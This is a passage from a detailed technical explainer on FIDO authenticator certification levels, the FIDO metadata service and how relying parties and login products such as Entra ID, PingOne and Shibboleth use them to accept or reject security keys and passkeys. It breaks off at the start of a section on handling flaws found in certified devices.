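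| Certification type | Full certification | The product went through a complete procedure, not just a review of changes |
| Protocol | FIDO2 CTAP v2.1 PS | The kit uses version 2.1 of CTAP; PS stands for Proposed Standard |
| Security profile | End user | Presumably the consumer profile, which excludes enterprise attestation |

The level does not appear in any of the eight lines, but the FIDO Alliance requires the certificate to include it, along with the number of the evaluation report and the dates on which the Alliance approved the questionnaire and the report. Where they apply, the certificate must also list the laboratory, the companion program and any outside certificates. A relying party should therefore check the official record, and Mobile-ID itself recommends linking to it for security and compliance teams.

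In the policy's format, a certificate number includes the version of the requirements. Mobile-ID's number has only 14 characters and appears to consist of a prefix, the year and a running number, so it does not show which version the Alliance applied. Readers cannot infer the version from the issue date either, because versions 1.5 and 1.6 were both valid that day.

The policy requires a model identifier on certificates for the older UAF protocol, but its list of certificate contents does not mention the AAGUID of a FIDO2 authenticator. The relying party's server therefore needs the authenticator's metadata to match an incoming registration to a certificate, and vendors can choose not to publish theirs in the BLOB.

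Even a complete certificate does not describe the weaknesses the evaluators found or how much effort an attack would take. Mobile-ID recommends its kit for uses such as remote access and protecting privileged accounts, and presents the certificate as a reason for banks to trust the kit. The certificate is evidence that the kit implements the protocol correctly and that its design passed a paper-based review, but not that the kit would withstand malware that has taken over a customer's phone.

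### When the product changes

A vendor that wants to change a certified product describes the changes in an impact report. The security secretariat then classifies them.

- A non-interfering change does not affect the security requirements. Examples are a new name, faster performance or a fix to an ordinary function. The vendor repeats the conformance tests, and the Alliance adds a public addendum to the certificate.
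- A minor change has a small effect on security, such as a bug fix indirectly related to a security feature. The secretariat (at L1) or the laboratory (at other levels) examines only what has changed. The vendor also repeats the interoperability test, and the Alliance issues an addendum.
- A major change could alter how well the product resists attack. Examples are a different cryptographic algorithm, a new countermeasure or a redesign of the boundary. The product goes through certification again, with as much reuse of earlier results as possible, and a new certificate replaces the old one.

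Several minor changes can together count as a major one. Changes are classed by how much they affect security, even if they improve it, so a vendor that adds a defence against a new attack may face the longest procedure. That could discourage some useful updates, but a hurried countermeasure can introduce new flaws, and a certificate for firmware the device no longer runs is of little use to a relying party. If a vendor does not report its changes, the Alliance can revoke the certificate.

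A vendor can move a product to a higher level by completing the security evaluation for that level, without repeating the conformance and interoperability tests. It can also ask for a lower level if the product no longer meets the higher one. The Alliance then issues a certificate with the new level but the original date, so readers cannot tell from the date that the level has changed.

A certificate can remain valid for years if neither the product nor its level changes, and the policy does not list an expiry date among a certificate's contents. When the Alliance revises its test procedures, vendors can usually use the old version for new certifications for six months after a minor revision or a year after a major one. In an emergency, the old version expires immediately, even for products under evaluation. Existing certificates remain valid in all these cases. Token2's *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*,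 an online tool for browsing the BLOB, still shows an L1 entry from September 2018 for a Feitian fingerprint key. A relying party concerned about recent attacks should check a certificate's age as well as its level.

### How many products hold each level

The Token2 viewer covers FIDO2 authenticators. The table compares its 31 May 2025 copy of the metadata with a later copy whose newest entries date from 25 April 2026.

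| Level | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 134 | 157 |
| L1+ | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 54 | 101 |
| L3 | 0 | 0 |
| L3+ | 0 | 1 |

The later copy also contains one certified model without a stated level, which brings the total to 260 certified entries. Only one of these, a USB security key from Infineon, is certified at L3+.

L2 certificates have grown in number much faster than L1 certificates. Part of the increase comes from upgrades. Four Swissbit keys that Token2 listed at L1 in 2025 had reached L2 by March 2026. The L2 total also overstates the choice of vendors, because 62 of the 101 entries belong to Yubico, which has separate entries for consumer and enterprise versions, different connectors and successive generations of its keys.

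The program was already fairly large in its second year. At the end of 2019 the Alliance's certification director, Rae Hayward, counted 107 authenticator certifications at L1 and L2. She counted certifications rather than entries in the BLOB, and may have included products for FIDO's older protocols, so her figure is not directly comparable with Token2's.

The BLOB can also miss certified products, because vendors can leave out their metadata. Vendors can also ask the Alliance to keep a certification confidential, which keeps the product off the Alliance's public list too. Eviden (2025) announced its L3+ certification in December 2025, but the April 2026 copy of the BLOB has no L3+ entry under the company's name. The true number of L3+ products is therefore probably higher than one, though still low. Biometric Update's *Infineon gains FIDO Level 3+ certification on Secora ID V2 platform*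 refers to a "small list" of such products, and Biometric Update also reported Infineon's launch of an L3+ security key in July 2026.

A relying party that used the April 2026 metadata to require at least L2 could accept 102 models, but only one if it required at least L3.

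## Publishing and reading the device metadata

To apply a rule such as "L2 or better", a relying party's server must identify each authenticator model and find its certification automatically. It looks up both in a local copy of the metadata BLOB, so it doesn't contact the FIDO Alliance when a user registers or logs in, and the Alliance doesn't learn which devices a site's users own.

### What the file contains

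The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2026) defines the BLOB as a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data. The token is a long string of text in three parts: a header, a payload and a signature that covers both. The header gives the time of issue and currently also contains the certificates for checking the signature. The payload has four elements:

- a legal notice, under which anyone who downloads the file accepts the Alliance's terms
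- a serial number, which goes up by exactly one whenever the contents change
- a next-update date, the latest date for a new edition
- a list of entries, one for each authenticator model

The format still requires the next-update date, but the Alliance discourages servers from using it and plans to remove it.

Each entry contains the model's identifier (the AAGUID for FIDO2), the vendor's metadata statement, the status reports and the date those reports last changed. It can also link to a list of individual rogue devices. The list identifies each device by its secret attestation key, so it works only for ECDAA, where every device has its own key, and only after someone has obtained that key.

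The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2018) still used the older table-of-contents design, in which a server downloaded each statement separately. The current BLOB includes the statements, so one download and one signature cover them all.

### Checking the file, then the device

The server runs the first six steps below when it looks for a new edition, and the last two when a user registers a device.

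1. It requests the BLOB and gives the serial number of its stored copy. If there is no newer edition, the service replies "not modified" and sends no file.
2. It traces the certificate behind the BLOB's signature to a root certificate that it already trusts, currently Root R46 from the commercial certificate authority GlobalSign. If the header gives a web address for the certificates, the address must belong to the same site as the BLOB.
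3. It consults revocation lists to make sure that every certificate in this chain is still valid.
4. It verifies the signature.
5. It compares serial numbers and discards the new file unless its number is higher than that of the stored copy.
6. It stores the file, notes the time of issue and updates the status of every model it might accept.
7. It looks up the new device's AAGUID and finds the vendor's certificates in the metadata statement.
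8. It checks that the device's attestation leads back to one of those certificates. The vendor may have listed a root certificate, an intermediate one or the attestation certificate itself.

Step 5 stops an attacker from replacing the server's copy with an older BLOB that has a valid signature but doesn't mention a recent flaw. A newly installed server has no earlier number to compare against, so it could still accept an old BLOB while the signing certificate remains valid. It should therefore also check when the BLOB was issued.

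GlobalSign issues certificates to many organizations, so a certificate issued to another customer might pass step 2 unless the server also checks that the signing certificate belongs to mds.fidoalliance.org. The Alliance's processing rules do not mention this check.

The Alliance requires revocation checks only for the certificates used to verify the BLOB's signature. The maker of the server software decides whether to check the vendors' certificates as well. A server that skips this check can detect a compromised vendor certificate only if the Alliance publishes a status report about it.

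### Reading an entry

The KEY-ID security key, which has a secure element but only an L1 certificate, is a real example. In the BLOB's notation, the values that Token2's viewer shows for it look like this:

```json
{
  "aaguid": "d91c5288-0ef0-49b7-b8ae-21ca0aa6b3f3",
  "metadataStatement": {
    "description": "KEY-ID FIDO2 Authenticator",
    "attachmentHint": ["external", "wired"],
    "keyProtection": ["hardware", "secure_element"]
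  },
  "statusReports": [
    { "status": "FIDO_CERTIFIED_L1" }
  ]
}
```

A complete entry has many more fields. The FIDO Alliance illustrates them with a fictional FIDO2 security key, which also has a secure element and an L1 certificate.

| Field | Value for the fictional key | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `keyProtection` | `hardware`, `secure_element` | An attacker has to break the secure element to extract the login key or the attestation key |
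| `attestationTypes` | `basic_full` | The device signs with an attestation key from the vendor, normally shared by a whole batch |
| `userVerificationDetails` | Nothing, a touch, a PIN of at least four digits, or a PIN and a touch | The ways in which the device can check the user |
| `status` | `FIDO_CERTIFIED_L1` | The certification level |
| `effectiveDate` | 19 November 2020 | When the Alliance issued the certificate |
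| `certificateNumber` | FIDO2100020151221001 | How to find the official record |
| `certificationRequirementsVersion` | 1.0.1 | Which edition of the security requirements the evaluators applied |

The last field can settle a question that the certificate number sometimes leaves open, as it does for Mobile-ID's kit.

The fictional entry also contains a mistake. It gives 4 January 2019 as the date of the last status change, although its L1 report took effect in November 2020. A server that checked only this date would miss the L1 certification. The Alliance tells servers to compare the reports as well.

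When a device responds, a flag shows that the user passed one of the verification checks listed in the metadata, but not which one. If a device model accepts either a fingerprint or a PIN, a site can't use the flag to require the fingerprint.

Missing fields can also mislead. According to the FIDO Alliance, a server should make these assumptions when a vendor leaves out the field concerned:

- The authenticator uses the login key only to sign valid FIDO messages.
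- Each use of the login key requires a fresh check of the user.
- The login key cannot leave the device.

All three assumptions favour the vendor. But if the vendor omits the user verification methods, the server has to assume the device might use any method, or none.

The third assumption matters because some authenticators let users copy their login keys to other devices. FIDO certification doesn't cover the security of these multi-device keys, so an L2 status doesn't show how well a password manager protects a key it syncs between a phone and a laptop. For some models, every key may be copied. Others mark each key as copyable or not, so a site can distinguish the two kinds of key.

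### Which claims FIDO has checked

Under the FIDO Alliance's *Metadata Usage Terms (for Relying Parties or Service Providers)*, each metadata statement belongs to the vendor that contributed it. The Alliance's signature on the BLOB proves that the Alliance published the statement, but it does not prove that anyone tested every claim in it.

For certified models, someone has checked the most important claims. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2026), a review draft, lists fields that a vendor must submit for certification where they apply, including key protection, attestation types and user verification methods. If the vendor later publishes its metadata, these fields must match what it submitted.

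| Information in the entry | Where it comes from | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO level, date and certificate number | The Alliance's certification decision | The secretariat at L1; a laboratory and the secretariat above L1 |
| Key protection, attestation types and other mandatory fields of a certified model | The vendor | The secretariat at L1; a laboratory above L1 |
| Biometric error rates, without a biometric certificate | The vendor | Nobody independent |
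| Biometric error rates, with a biometric certificate | The vendor | Independent testers |
| FIPS 140 level | A separate FIPS certificate | Evaluators in the FIPS program |
| The statement of an uncertified model | The vendor | No FIDO evaluator |

Because L1 involves only a document review, the KEY-ID entry is evidence that the design includes a secure element, but not that a laboratory has tried to extract a key from the device.

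Biometric figures need particular caution, because a vendor can get an L1 or L2 certificate without providing them. In one of the Alliance's examples, a fingerprint reader wrongly accepts a stranger's finger once in 50,000 attempts. If the user enrols five fingers, the chance rises to about one in 10,000. Both rates are for real fingers, not artificial copies.

### The twenty status values

An authenticator model starts out as "not FIDO certified", and each certificate adds a status report. Later reports can record a flaw, an update or the model's withdrawal.

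| Function | Status value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not certified | `NOT_FIDO_CERTIFIED` | The model has no FIDO certificate |
| | `SELF_ASSERTION_SUBMITTED` | The vendor has completed a checklist about its own product |
| FIDO certification | `FIDO_CERTIFIED` | The model passed the older functional certification, which L1 replaces |
| | `FIDO_CERTIFIED_L1`, `L1plus`, `L2`, `L2plus`, `L3`, `L3plus` | The model is certified at this level |
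| FIPS certification | `FIPS140_CERTIFIED_L1` to `L4` | The model is certified at this overall FIPS 140 level |
| Compromise warning | `USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS` | Malware can use the authenticator without the user's consent |
| | `ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE` | An attestation key is no longer secret, so attackers may be able to imitate the model |
| | `USER_KEY_REMOTE_COMPROMISE` | A weakness lets attackers guess, forge or extract keys or signatures |
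| | `USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE` | Someone who has the device can extract login keys |
| Update | `UPDATE_AVAILABLE` | New software or firmware is available |
| Withdrawal | `RETIRED` | The vendor no longer wants relying parties to accept the model |
| | `REVOKED` | The Alliance has decided that nobody should trust the model |

The latest report must reflect the model's current status, but a server also has to read the earlier reports to find the certification level and any known flaws. For example, if a model gets an L2 certificate, then a warning about its attestation key and finally an update, its latest report is `UPDATE_AVAILABLE`, which mentions neither L2 nor the flaw.

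The server also has to check version numbers. A warning can include the earliest affected firmware version, and an update report can include the version that fixes the problem. The server can compare these with the firmware version in the device's attestation certificate. A FIDO certification also applies to later firmware until a new report appears, so the BLOB can show a device as certified even if its vendor has changed the firmware without telling the Alliance.

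If a report about a stolen attestation key includes a batch certificate, a relying party can limit its response to that batch rather than apply it to the whole model.

Servers must silently ignore status values they don't recognize. This lets the Alliance add a status without breaking older software, but a server that predates `RETIRED` will ignore it and may continue to accept a withdrawn model.

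### Service updates in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the FIDO Alliance announced several additions to the service, as Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance broadens scope with new digital credentials work, deployments* (2025) mentioned. Relying parties could now check a model's FIPS level and whether its vendor had retired it. They could also avoid downloading the same file twice by sending the serial number of their local copy.

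FIPS reports have separate fields for the overall level and the level of physical security, because the two can differ. A relying party worried about stolen devices should look at the physical level.

The FIDO Alliance also launched a second service for names and logos that websites can show to users. Its *FIDO Convenience Metadata Service* (2025) takes this information from vendors and refers readers to the main service for anything security-related. The second service's processing rules don't include a signature check, so a site shouldn't use this data to decide which authenticators to accept.

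Version 3.1.1 of the metadata specification came later. It has the date 5 January 2026, and the FIDO Alliance (2026) put it into operation on 26 May. The release notes for 2026 describe these changes:

- In May, the service added values from the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Registry* (2026), the list of constants for all FIDO protocols. They include an attestation type for authenticators that provide no attestation, and a key protection type called `sync_fabric`. The Alliance also cut the download limit for each internet address from two a minute to one an hour.
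- In August, the BLOB's root certificate changed from GlobalSign Root R3 to R46. Vendors could also now list products certified under versions 1.6 and 1.7 of the security requirements.
- On 31 August, the Alliance added a cross-certificate that links R46 to R3, so that servers trusting only R3 can still verify the BLOB. The cross-certificate and R3 both expire on 18 March 2029.
- On 29 September, the Alliance fixed the service so that makers of credential managers, which store and synchronize login keys, could add their metadata. It plans to work with them and with the maintainers of a separate community list to move those entries into the official service.

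### Is the BLOB a complete registry?

The FIDO Alliance makes publication optional in its metadata requirements, and a vendor can wait until after certification to publish. These rules contradict the Alliance's description of the BLOB, on its page about the service, as "the complete, up-to-date registry of all FIDO certified devices". The apparent absence of Eviden's L3+ product from the April 2026 copy is consistent with the rules.

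Certified products can also be missing from the list because of delays. Version 1.6 of the security requirements dates from March 2025, but vendors couldn't list products certified under it until August 2026, so a product could have held a valid certificate for months without being eligible for the list.

The BLOB also contains models without a certificate, and one status value exists for them. It can include prototypes too. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of one whose entry the vendor retires when the final product replaces it. The service also accepts credential managers and authenticators without attestation. The documentation of Shibboleth, an open-source login system, is therefore out of date where it describes the metadata as covering only hardware authenticators with a vendor-certified attestation key.

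The Alliance warns that any new edition may also remove entries, but it doesn't tell relying parties what to do about users who have already registered a removed model. A server that replaces its whole copy will no longer recognize the model, while one that only updates existing entries may keep the old information indefinitely.

A relying party should therefore check a listed model's status before treating it as certified. If a model is not listed, its vendor may be able to supply the certificate and metadata directly.

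### What goes wrong with an old copy

A server with an old copy of the metadata file may not recognize new models. More seriously, it keeps accepting models that the Alliance has since revoked, and it misses warnings about stolen keys. The old file's signature is still valid, so checking it doesn't reveal the problem.

The FIDO Alliance gives conflicting advice on how often to check for updates. The specification recommends once a day for typical applications, but on its service page the Alliance suggests downloading the BLOB monthly because the data changes rarely. If a server downloads the BLOB on the first of each month and the Alliance revokes a model on the second, the server will accept new registrations of that model for about four more weeks. Checking daily would reduce the delay to a day at most, and the serial number would usually let the server skip the download.

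Some products nevertheless follow a monthly schedule. According to HCL Software's *Passkey Authenticator Metadata*, the company's Domino server can download the file automatically once a month, and the Alliance generally updates it on the first of the month. Nevis, another maker of login software, has found that new editions appear considerably more often than the next-update date suggests. Its *FIDO2 Authenticator Metadata* explains that the Nevis server uses this date to schedule downloads, waiting at least one day and at most 30. The Alliance's plan to remove the date will affect software that works this way.

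A server can also fall behind because an update fails. Nevis' *Local metadata workaround for older releases* describes two such failures:

- Older versions of the company's server do not know a value that now appears in the BLOB. They reject the whole file instead of skipping the affected entries.
- When the root certificate changed in August, servers that trusted only the old one could no longer verify the BLOB. The cross-certificate added on 31 August lets them do so again until it expires.

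An administrator could easily misdiagnose the problem when both failures occurred together. The software reads the contents before it checks the certificates, so installing the new root didn't change the error messages until the administrator also upgraded the software. If updates keep failing, the stored metadata eventually expires. A server that can't load the metadata when it restarts will still start up, but it logs a warning and its health check reports the metadata service as down.

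Administrators can give the server a local file instead of using the download, but Nevis recommends this only as a temporary measure. The server reads the file once at start-up and never warns that it is out of date. It also skips the usual filtering by status, so it accepts a model from the file even if the Alliance has revoked its certification or never certified it. SimpleWebAuthn's *Metadata Service* describes a programming library that likewise loads stored statements without validating them, because it assumes the operator trusts them. Nevis advises customers to replace the local file at least monthly and to record the serial number of the BLOB it came from, because the file doesn't show how old it is.

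## Setting the rules for accepting or rejecting devices

With a current copy of the BLOB, a server can look up the level, status and hardware of any listed model. The relying party still has to decide which of these facts should stop a user from registering a device. The FIDO Alliance intends metadata to support "risk-based policy decisions about transactions involving a particular authenticator", but most login products offer a simpler rule that either accepts or rejects a device.

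### What a relying party has to decide

The most important decision is whether to require attestation, because the other rules depend on it. Without a valid attestation, any program can claim any AAGUID. Microsoft therefore tells administrators of Entra ID, its login service for organizations, to treat a list of allowed models as "a policy guide rather than a strict security control" if they don't enforce attestation. A site that doesn't use attestation accepts more devices, learns less about its users and has no metadata to maintain. It still gets FIDO's protection against phishing, which comes from the login key.

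A relying party that requires attestation can set a minimum certification level or name the models it accepts. A minimum level admits new products without further work and treats all vendors alike, but it leaves the judgement to the FIDO Alliance. Few models are certified at L3 or above, so a minimum that high leaves little choice. Naming models suits an organization that has tested particular devices and can support them, but someone has to maintain the list. Microsoft's table of security keys that qualify for Entra lists "YubiKey 5 Series with NFC" four times, each with a different AAGUID. An administrator who allowed only one of the four would turn away employees whose keys have the same name but a different AAGUID.

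Relying parties also have to decide how to treat each status value. Few would want to accept a model that the Alliance has revoked, but the compromise warnings need more thought. A flaw that lets a thief extract keys from a stolen device matters a good deal to a company whose executives travel, and much less to a shop whose customers mostly face remote attackers. After the theft of an attestation key, blocking one batch may be enough. If the status report doesn't identify the batch, Authelia's *WebAuthn*, the documentation of an open-source login server, advises relying parties to reject all new registrations of the model. Blocking every model with an available update would usually be a mistake, because it would penalize vendors for publishing fixes.

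It is harder to set a rule for unknown models, because an unlisted device may be new, uncertified or an imitation. An attacker's program can pick an AAGUID that appears on no list, so a site that accepts unknown models can't rely on its filter to stop imitations. But rejecting all unknown models also turns away certified products whose vendors have not published their metadata. The site could accept unknown devices only for low-risk uses, or hold each registration until an administrator reviews it.

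Finally, the relying party has to decide whether to check devices again after registration. A device normally sends its attestation only once, so a later check compares the stored AAGUID and certificates with newer metadata. This can catch a model that the Alliance revoked after the user registered it, but it may lock out a user who did nothing wrong. Checking only at registration avoids this and leaves old devices unaffected when the rules change. In Entra, for example, employees who registered a device without attestation can keep signing in with it after an administrator starts to require attestation.

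### Five devices and three policies

Suppose five people try to register these invented authenticators at a shop, a bank and a government agency.

| Device | FIDO level | Other status reports | FIPS 140 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster, a passkey synced by a password manager | None | None, and it sends no attestation | None |
| Birch, a USB key | L1 | None | Overall 2, physical 3 |
| Cedar, a USB key | L2 | `UPDATE_AVAILABLE` | None |
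| Dune, a smart card | L3+ | `USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE` | Overall 2, physical 3 |
| Elm, a USB key | L2 | None | Overall 2, physical 3 |

The three organizations have different rules:

- The shop doesn't request attestation and accepts any device that follows the protocol.
- The bank requires attestation from a listed model certified at L2 or higher. It rejects models with any of the four compromise warnings and models that are retired or revoked. If an update is available, it accepts the device and asks the customer to install the update.
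- The agency requires attestation from a listed model with a FIDO certificate at any level. The model must also have a FIPS 140 certificate with at least level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. The agency rejects the same status values as the bank.

| Device | Shop | Bank | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | Accepts | Rejects: no attestation | Rejects: no attestation |
| Birch | Accepts | Rejects: below L2 | Accepts |
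| Cedar | Accepts | Accepts and asks for the update | Rejects: no FIPS certificate |
| Dune | Accepts | Rejects: compromise warning | Rejects: compromise warning |
| Elm | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The bank accepts Cedar and rejects Birch, while the agency does the opposite, so neither is simply stricter than the other. Both reject Dune, even though it has the highest certification level of the five and a server that read only that level would have ranked it first.

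The shop accepts Dune because it never finds out which model the customer has. That is a reasonable risk for the shop, since the attack requires the card itself. The bank's rejection of Aster is more debatable, because a customer who goes back to a password and a code sent by text message loses Aster's protection against phishing.

The bank could avoid this with a graded policy. It might accept all five devices for viewing an account, but only Cedar and Elm for adding a new payee. It would then have to store the result of each check with the customer's key, and the payment system would have to look up that result every time.

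Even the simple rule "L2 or higher" needs careful programming, because the server has to use the level currently in force, which may not be clear from the certificate's date. A model that has moved up from L1 to L2 can have a status report for each level, so a server that rejects any model with an L1 report would wrongly reject it. A server that uses the highest level it finds would keep accepting a model that has since dropped from L2 to L1.

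### Microsoft Entra ID

When an administrator enforces attestation, Entra accepts only models with a FIDO2 certificate, which Microsoft says "can be at any level". The vendor must also publish its metadata and root certificates through the FIDO Alliance. The metadata must show that the device checks the user by PIN or biometrics, can store keys that work without a username, and supports an extension used for unlocking Windows offline. Apart from the user check, these conditions concern compatibility more than resistance to attack.

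Microsoft's table of eligible models shows whether a key has a fingerprint reader and how it connects, but it has no column for the certification level. The table includes both the L1-certified KEY-ID device and Yubico's L2-certified keys. A product name can include the level, as in "Precision InnaIT Key FIDO 2 Level 2 certified". Microsoft imports new metadata monthly, so Entra can take up to four weeks to recognize a newly listed key.

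Administrators can use up to three profiles to set different rules for different groups of employees. In Microsoft's example, IT administrators, executives and engineers must use attested keys that stay on one device, while staff in human resources and sales may also use synced passkeys without attestation. Each profile can also allow or block particular AAGUIDs. Unlike the attestation rule, these lists also apply at sign-in, so an employee can no longer log in with a model the administrator has removed.

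If a user belongs to several groups, Entra accepts any passkey that satisfies at least one of the user's profiles. An executive who is also in the sales group could therefore register a synced passkey, despite the stricter rule for executives.

An administrator can also require a specific key model for access to a sensitive resource, which comes close to the graded, transaction-based policy that the FIDO Alliance has in mind. However, the administrator has to build the grades from AAGUIDs, because the settings don't include a minimum FIDO level. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Important Change Coming for Entra ID Passkeys in November 2025* (2025), companies commonly choose which models to support by AAGUID.

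When Microsoft automatically moved organizations to the new profiles, it also used the attestation setting to decide which passkeys each organization would allow, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra ID will auto-enable passkey profiles, synced passkeys*. Organizations that enforced attestation got only device-bound passkeys, and the others got synced ones as well. An administrator who had left attestation off years earlier, perhaps to avoid support calls, could have allowed synced passkeys without separately deciding to.

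### Ping, Shibboleth and other products

Ping Identity's *FIDO Policies* lists five options for PingOne, the company's login service:

- `NONE` accepts all FIDO devices and doesn't request attestation.
- `AUDIT_ONLY` requests attestation and logs the result, but doesn't reject anything.
- `GLOBAL` accepts the models in PingOne's own table, which combines the FIDO Alliance's metadata with any devices the customer has added.
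- `CERTIFIED` accepts only FIDO-certified models.
- `SPECIFIC` accepts only models that the customer has selected.

Before adopting a stricter rule, an organization can use the audit option to count how many of its users the rule would affect. None of the five options sets a minimum certification level, so a customer that wanted L2 or higher would have to find the qualifying models itself and enter them under `SPECIFIC`.

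Ping has a separate setting for synced passkeys. Customers can also have PingOne repeat the attestation-related checks at every login. For enterprise attestation, PingOne can compare the device's unique identifier with one stored for the employee, so that only the key issued to that person will register.

Shibboleth, the open-source login system, doesn't check metadata unless an administrator turns the feature on. Shibboleth's *WebAuthnMetadata* explains that the software then accepts only listed models that the FIDO Alliance hasn't revoked. The administrator must also change a second setting so that the server requests attestation. New metadata takes effect only after a restart. Because changes to the Alliance's file have broken the software's parser, Shibboleth recommends downloading each edition by hand and trying it on a test server first. This protects the login service from an outage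 but delays when a revocation takes effect.

Programmers who build their own login server often start from a library, whose defaults can become the site's policy. Debian's *metadata.go* is a source file from go-webauthn, a library for the Go programming language. Version 0.10.2 lists five undesirable status values:

- `ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE`
- `USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS`
- `USER_KEY_REMOTE_COMPROMISE`
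- `USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE`
- `REVOKED`

The list of statuses that call for rejecting a device doesn't include `NOT_FIDO_CERTIFIED`. A site that relied on this list alone would accept an uncertified model with no reported security problems and reject an L3+ card whose keys a thief could extract. The list predates the `RETIRED` status, so it doesn't cover withdrawn models either.

A later version lets developers write their own lists of desired and undesired values. According to pkg.go.dev's *metadata* (2025), the library's reference documentation, a model passes if its reports contain all of the desired values and none of the undesired ones. These lists can't express "this level or higher". If a developer lists both L2 and L3 as desired, a model needs a report for each. If the developer lists only L2, a model that went straight to L3 fails. Listing L1 as undesired might exclude models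 that started at L1 and have since moved up. Developers who need a minimum level can replace the checking function with their own.

The library has separate switches for unknown models and for devices that send an AAGUID of all zeros. It can recheck a stored login key at every login or on a schedule, but the developer must write the code that starts these checks, according to pkg.go.dev.

StrongKey, which makes a FIDO server, comes closer to using the levels individually. Its customers can specify how the server should handle each status value, including each certification level, when someone registers a device. However, the documented levels run from L1 to L5, while the FIDO Alliance's current scale ends at L3+. StrongKey's list also omits L1+, L2+ and L3+, so a customer following it would have no rule for Infineon's L3+ key.

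Rublon (2025), another login company, builds a single list of trusted models from the metadata every week. The list includes finished products from many vendors, a card whose name ends in "Draft", and several YubiKey previews. Rublon also supports self-attested keys and keys for the older U2F protocol, which skip the metadata check, so a device that isn't on the list may still be accepted.

### What US and European rules require

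In SP 800-63B-4 (2025), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the US government's own three levels of authentication assurance. The highest requires a login method that resists phishing and a private key that nobody can export from the device, which rules out synced passkeys. For devices that federal agencies buy, NIST relies on FIPS 140 validation, so a high FIDO level is no substitute for a FIPS certificate. A vendor that wants to sell to both banks and agencies may need to pay for both evaluations.

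Authelia publishes settings that it describes as compliant with NIST's recommendations. They require attestation, prohibit synced passkeys and accept only listed models that have no unwanted status. They set no minimum FIDO level. Authelia's list of status values has no FIPS entries, so an agency that needs a FIPS-validated device would have to check validation separately.

In the European Union, payment companies must follow Delegated Regulation 2018/389 on strong customer authentication. If a customer proves their identity with something they possess, such as a card or phone, the company must take measures to prevent anyone from copying it. For phones and other multi-purpose devices, the company must also use separate secure execution environments and have ways to make sure nobody has altered the software or the device.

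The second rule resembles FIDO's L2 requirement for a restricted operating environment, but the regulation doesn't mention FIDO levels. A bank could present an L2 certificate as part of its evidence, but it would still have to show that the rest of its login procedure complies. The rule against copying is a problem for synced passkeys, which are useful because they can move to a new phone. A bank that accepts them needs to justify copying by the customer's own password manager.

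### Why consumer sites have little reason to filter

Synced passkeys are the main practical obstacle to requiring attestation. With a synced passkey, the customer's device creates a login key, encrypts it and stores it with a cloud service such as Apple's or Google's, and the customer's other devices can retrieve it from there. According to Microsoft, synced passkeys don't support attestation. A shop that required attestation would turn away customers who use the password manager built into their phone or browser.

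Listing credential managers in the FIDO Alliance's metadata doesn't remove this obstacle, because a site can't confirm that a passkey came from the listed product without a signed attestation.

Rejecting these customers could make their accounts less secure. Microsoft regards synced passkeys as resistant to phishing, even though it groups them with other unattested devices. A customer whose passkey is rejected will probably keep using a password, which can be phished on any device, rather than buy a certified security key for one shop. NIST makes a similar argument and advises federal agencies not to demand attestation on services for the general public.

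Filtering also costs the shop money. Rejected customers may leave or call for help, and staff then have to explain why a device that works elsewhere doesn't work here. The shop would also have to keep its metadata current, or it would reject new phones and keys for no reason a customer could understand.

Attestation also affects privacy, because it shows which model a person owns, and a rare model can help a site recognize the same person under another name. Shibboleth warns that users have to consent to sending an attestation and that identifying their devices may raise privacy concerns. The W3C standard makes "none" the default attestation preference, so a site doesn't request an attestation unless it changes the setting.

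A consumer site has the strongest case for filtering devices when one stolen login could do great damage and the customer has agreed to special conditions, for example if a brokerage sends its wealthier clients a security key. Even then, the site can require an attested key for those accounts only.

### Why workplaces filter

An employer can solve most of these problems because it can buy the devices. If it rejects an employee's own key, it can hand out another, and an administrator can restore access when a key breaks. Employees also lose less privacy, because the employer already knows who they are and may have a record of the keys it issued. Meanwhile, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may reach the whole company's data.

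Attestation also gives the employer evidence that its rules are being followed. Microsoft warns that without attestation, Entra can't guarantee any attribute of a passkey, including whether it is synced or bound to one device. A company that has promised its auditors that administrators' keys never leave their hardware needs attestation to show it. Yubico argues that a site can be sure a device is certified only if the registration comes from a known and trusted model. Yubico sells such devices and benefits from policies that require them, but its reasoning applies to any vendor's keys.

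Filtering still has drawbacks for workplaces. In June, during the preview of Entra passkeys stored on Windows computers, Microsoft (2026) documented that these passkeys don't support attestation, so employees can't register one if their profile enforces it. A company that follows Microsoft's advice for privileged accounts therefore excludes the passkeys built into Windows. It can buy separate security keys for the affected employees, or create a second profile that allows the Windows passkeys by AAGUID and accept that nobody can verify the model.

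### Do the levels work as a scale?

A researcher could fairly easily count the sites that request attestation, because the request passes through the user's browser. That count would not show how many sites filter devices, because a PingOne customer may request attestation only for its logs, and a Shibboleth administrator may want to display the device's name. To measure filtering, the researcher would have to try registering devices of different certification levels at each site and record which ones it refused. The product documentation describes the available settings but not how many customers use them.

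Entra, PingOne and Shibboleth treat certification or a listing in the metadata as a yes-or-no condition, and none of them has a setting for a minimum FIDO level. StrongKey lets customers treat levels differently, but its list of levels is out of date. Where organizations set stricter requirements for some users than for others, as in Microsoft's separate rules for executives and sales staff, they distinguish between attested and unattested devices or between named models.

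This is partly because nearly all certified models are at L1 or L2, which leaves a relying party that wants a choice of products with only two workable minimums. An L1 minimum accepts any certified model, and an L2 minimum excludes those certified only at L1. For now, the six-grade scale mostly works as a yes-or-no filter, and it probably will until more vendors certify products at L3 and above.

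## Acting when a certified device is found to be flawed

Researchers sometimes find a flaw in an authenticator years after it passed its evaluation, when many people already use it. The FIDO Alliance's certification policy sets out what should happen next, from the first report to the possible loss of the certificate. The EUCLEAK flaw, made public in 2024, shows that a relying party may see little of this process.

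### From the first report to a score

Researchers, vendors and laboratories can report a flaw to the Alliance's security secretariat through a form on its website. The secretariat also monitors security alerts. It first sorts each flaw by urgency into one of four colours.

| Colour | When it applies | First step | Time to score the flaw after that |
|---|---|---|---|
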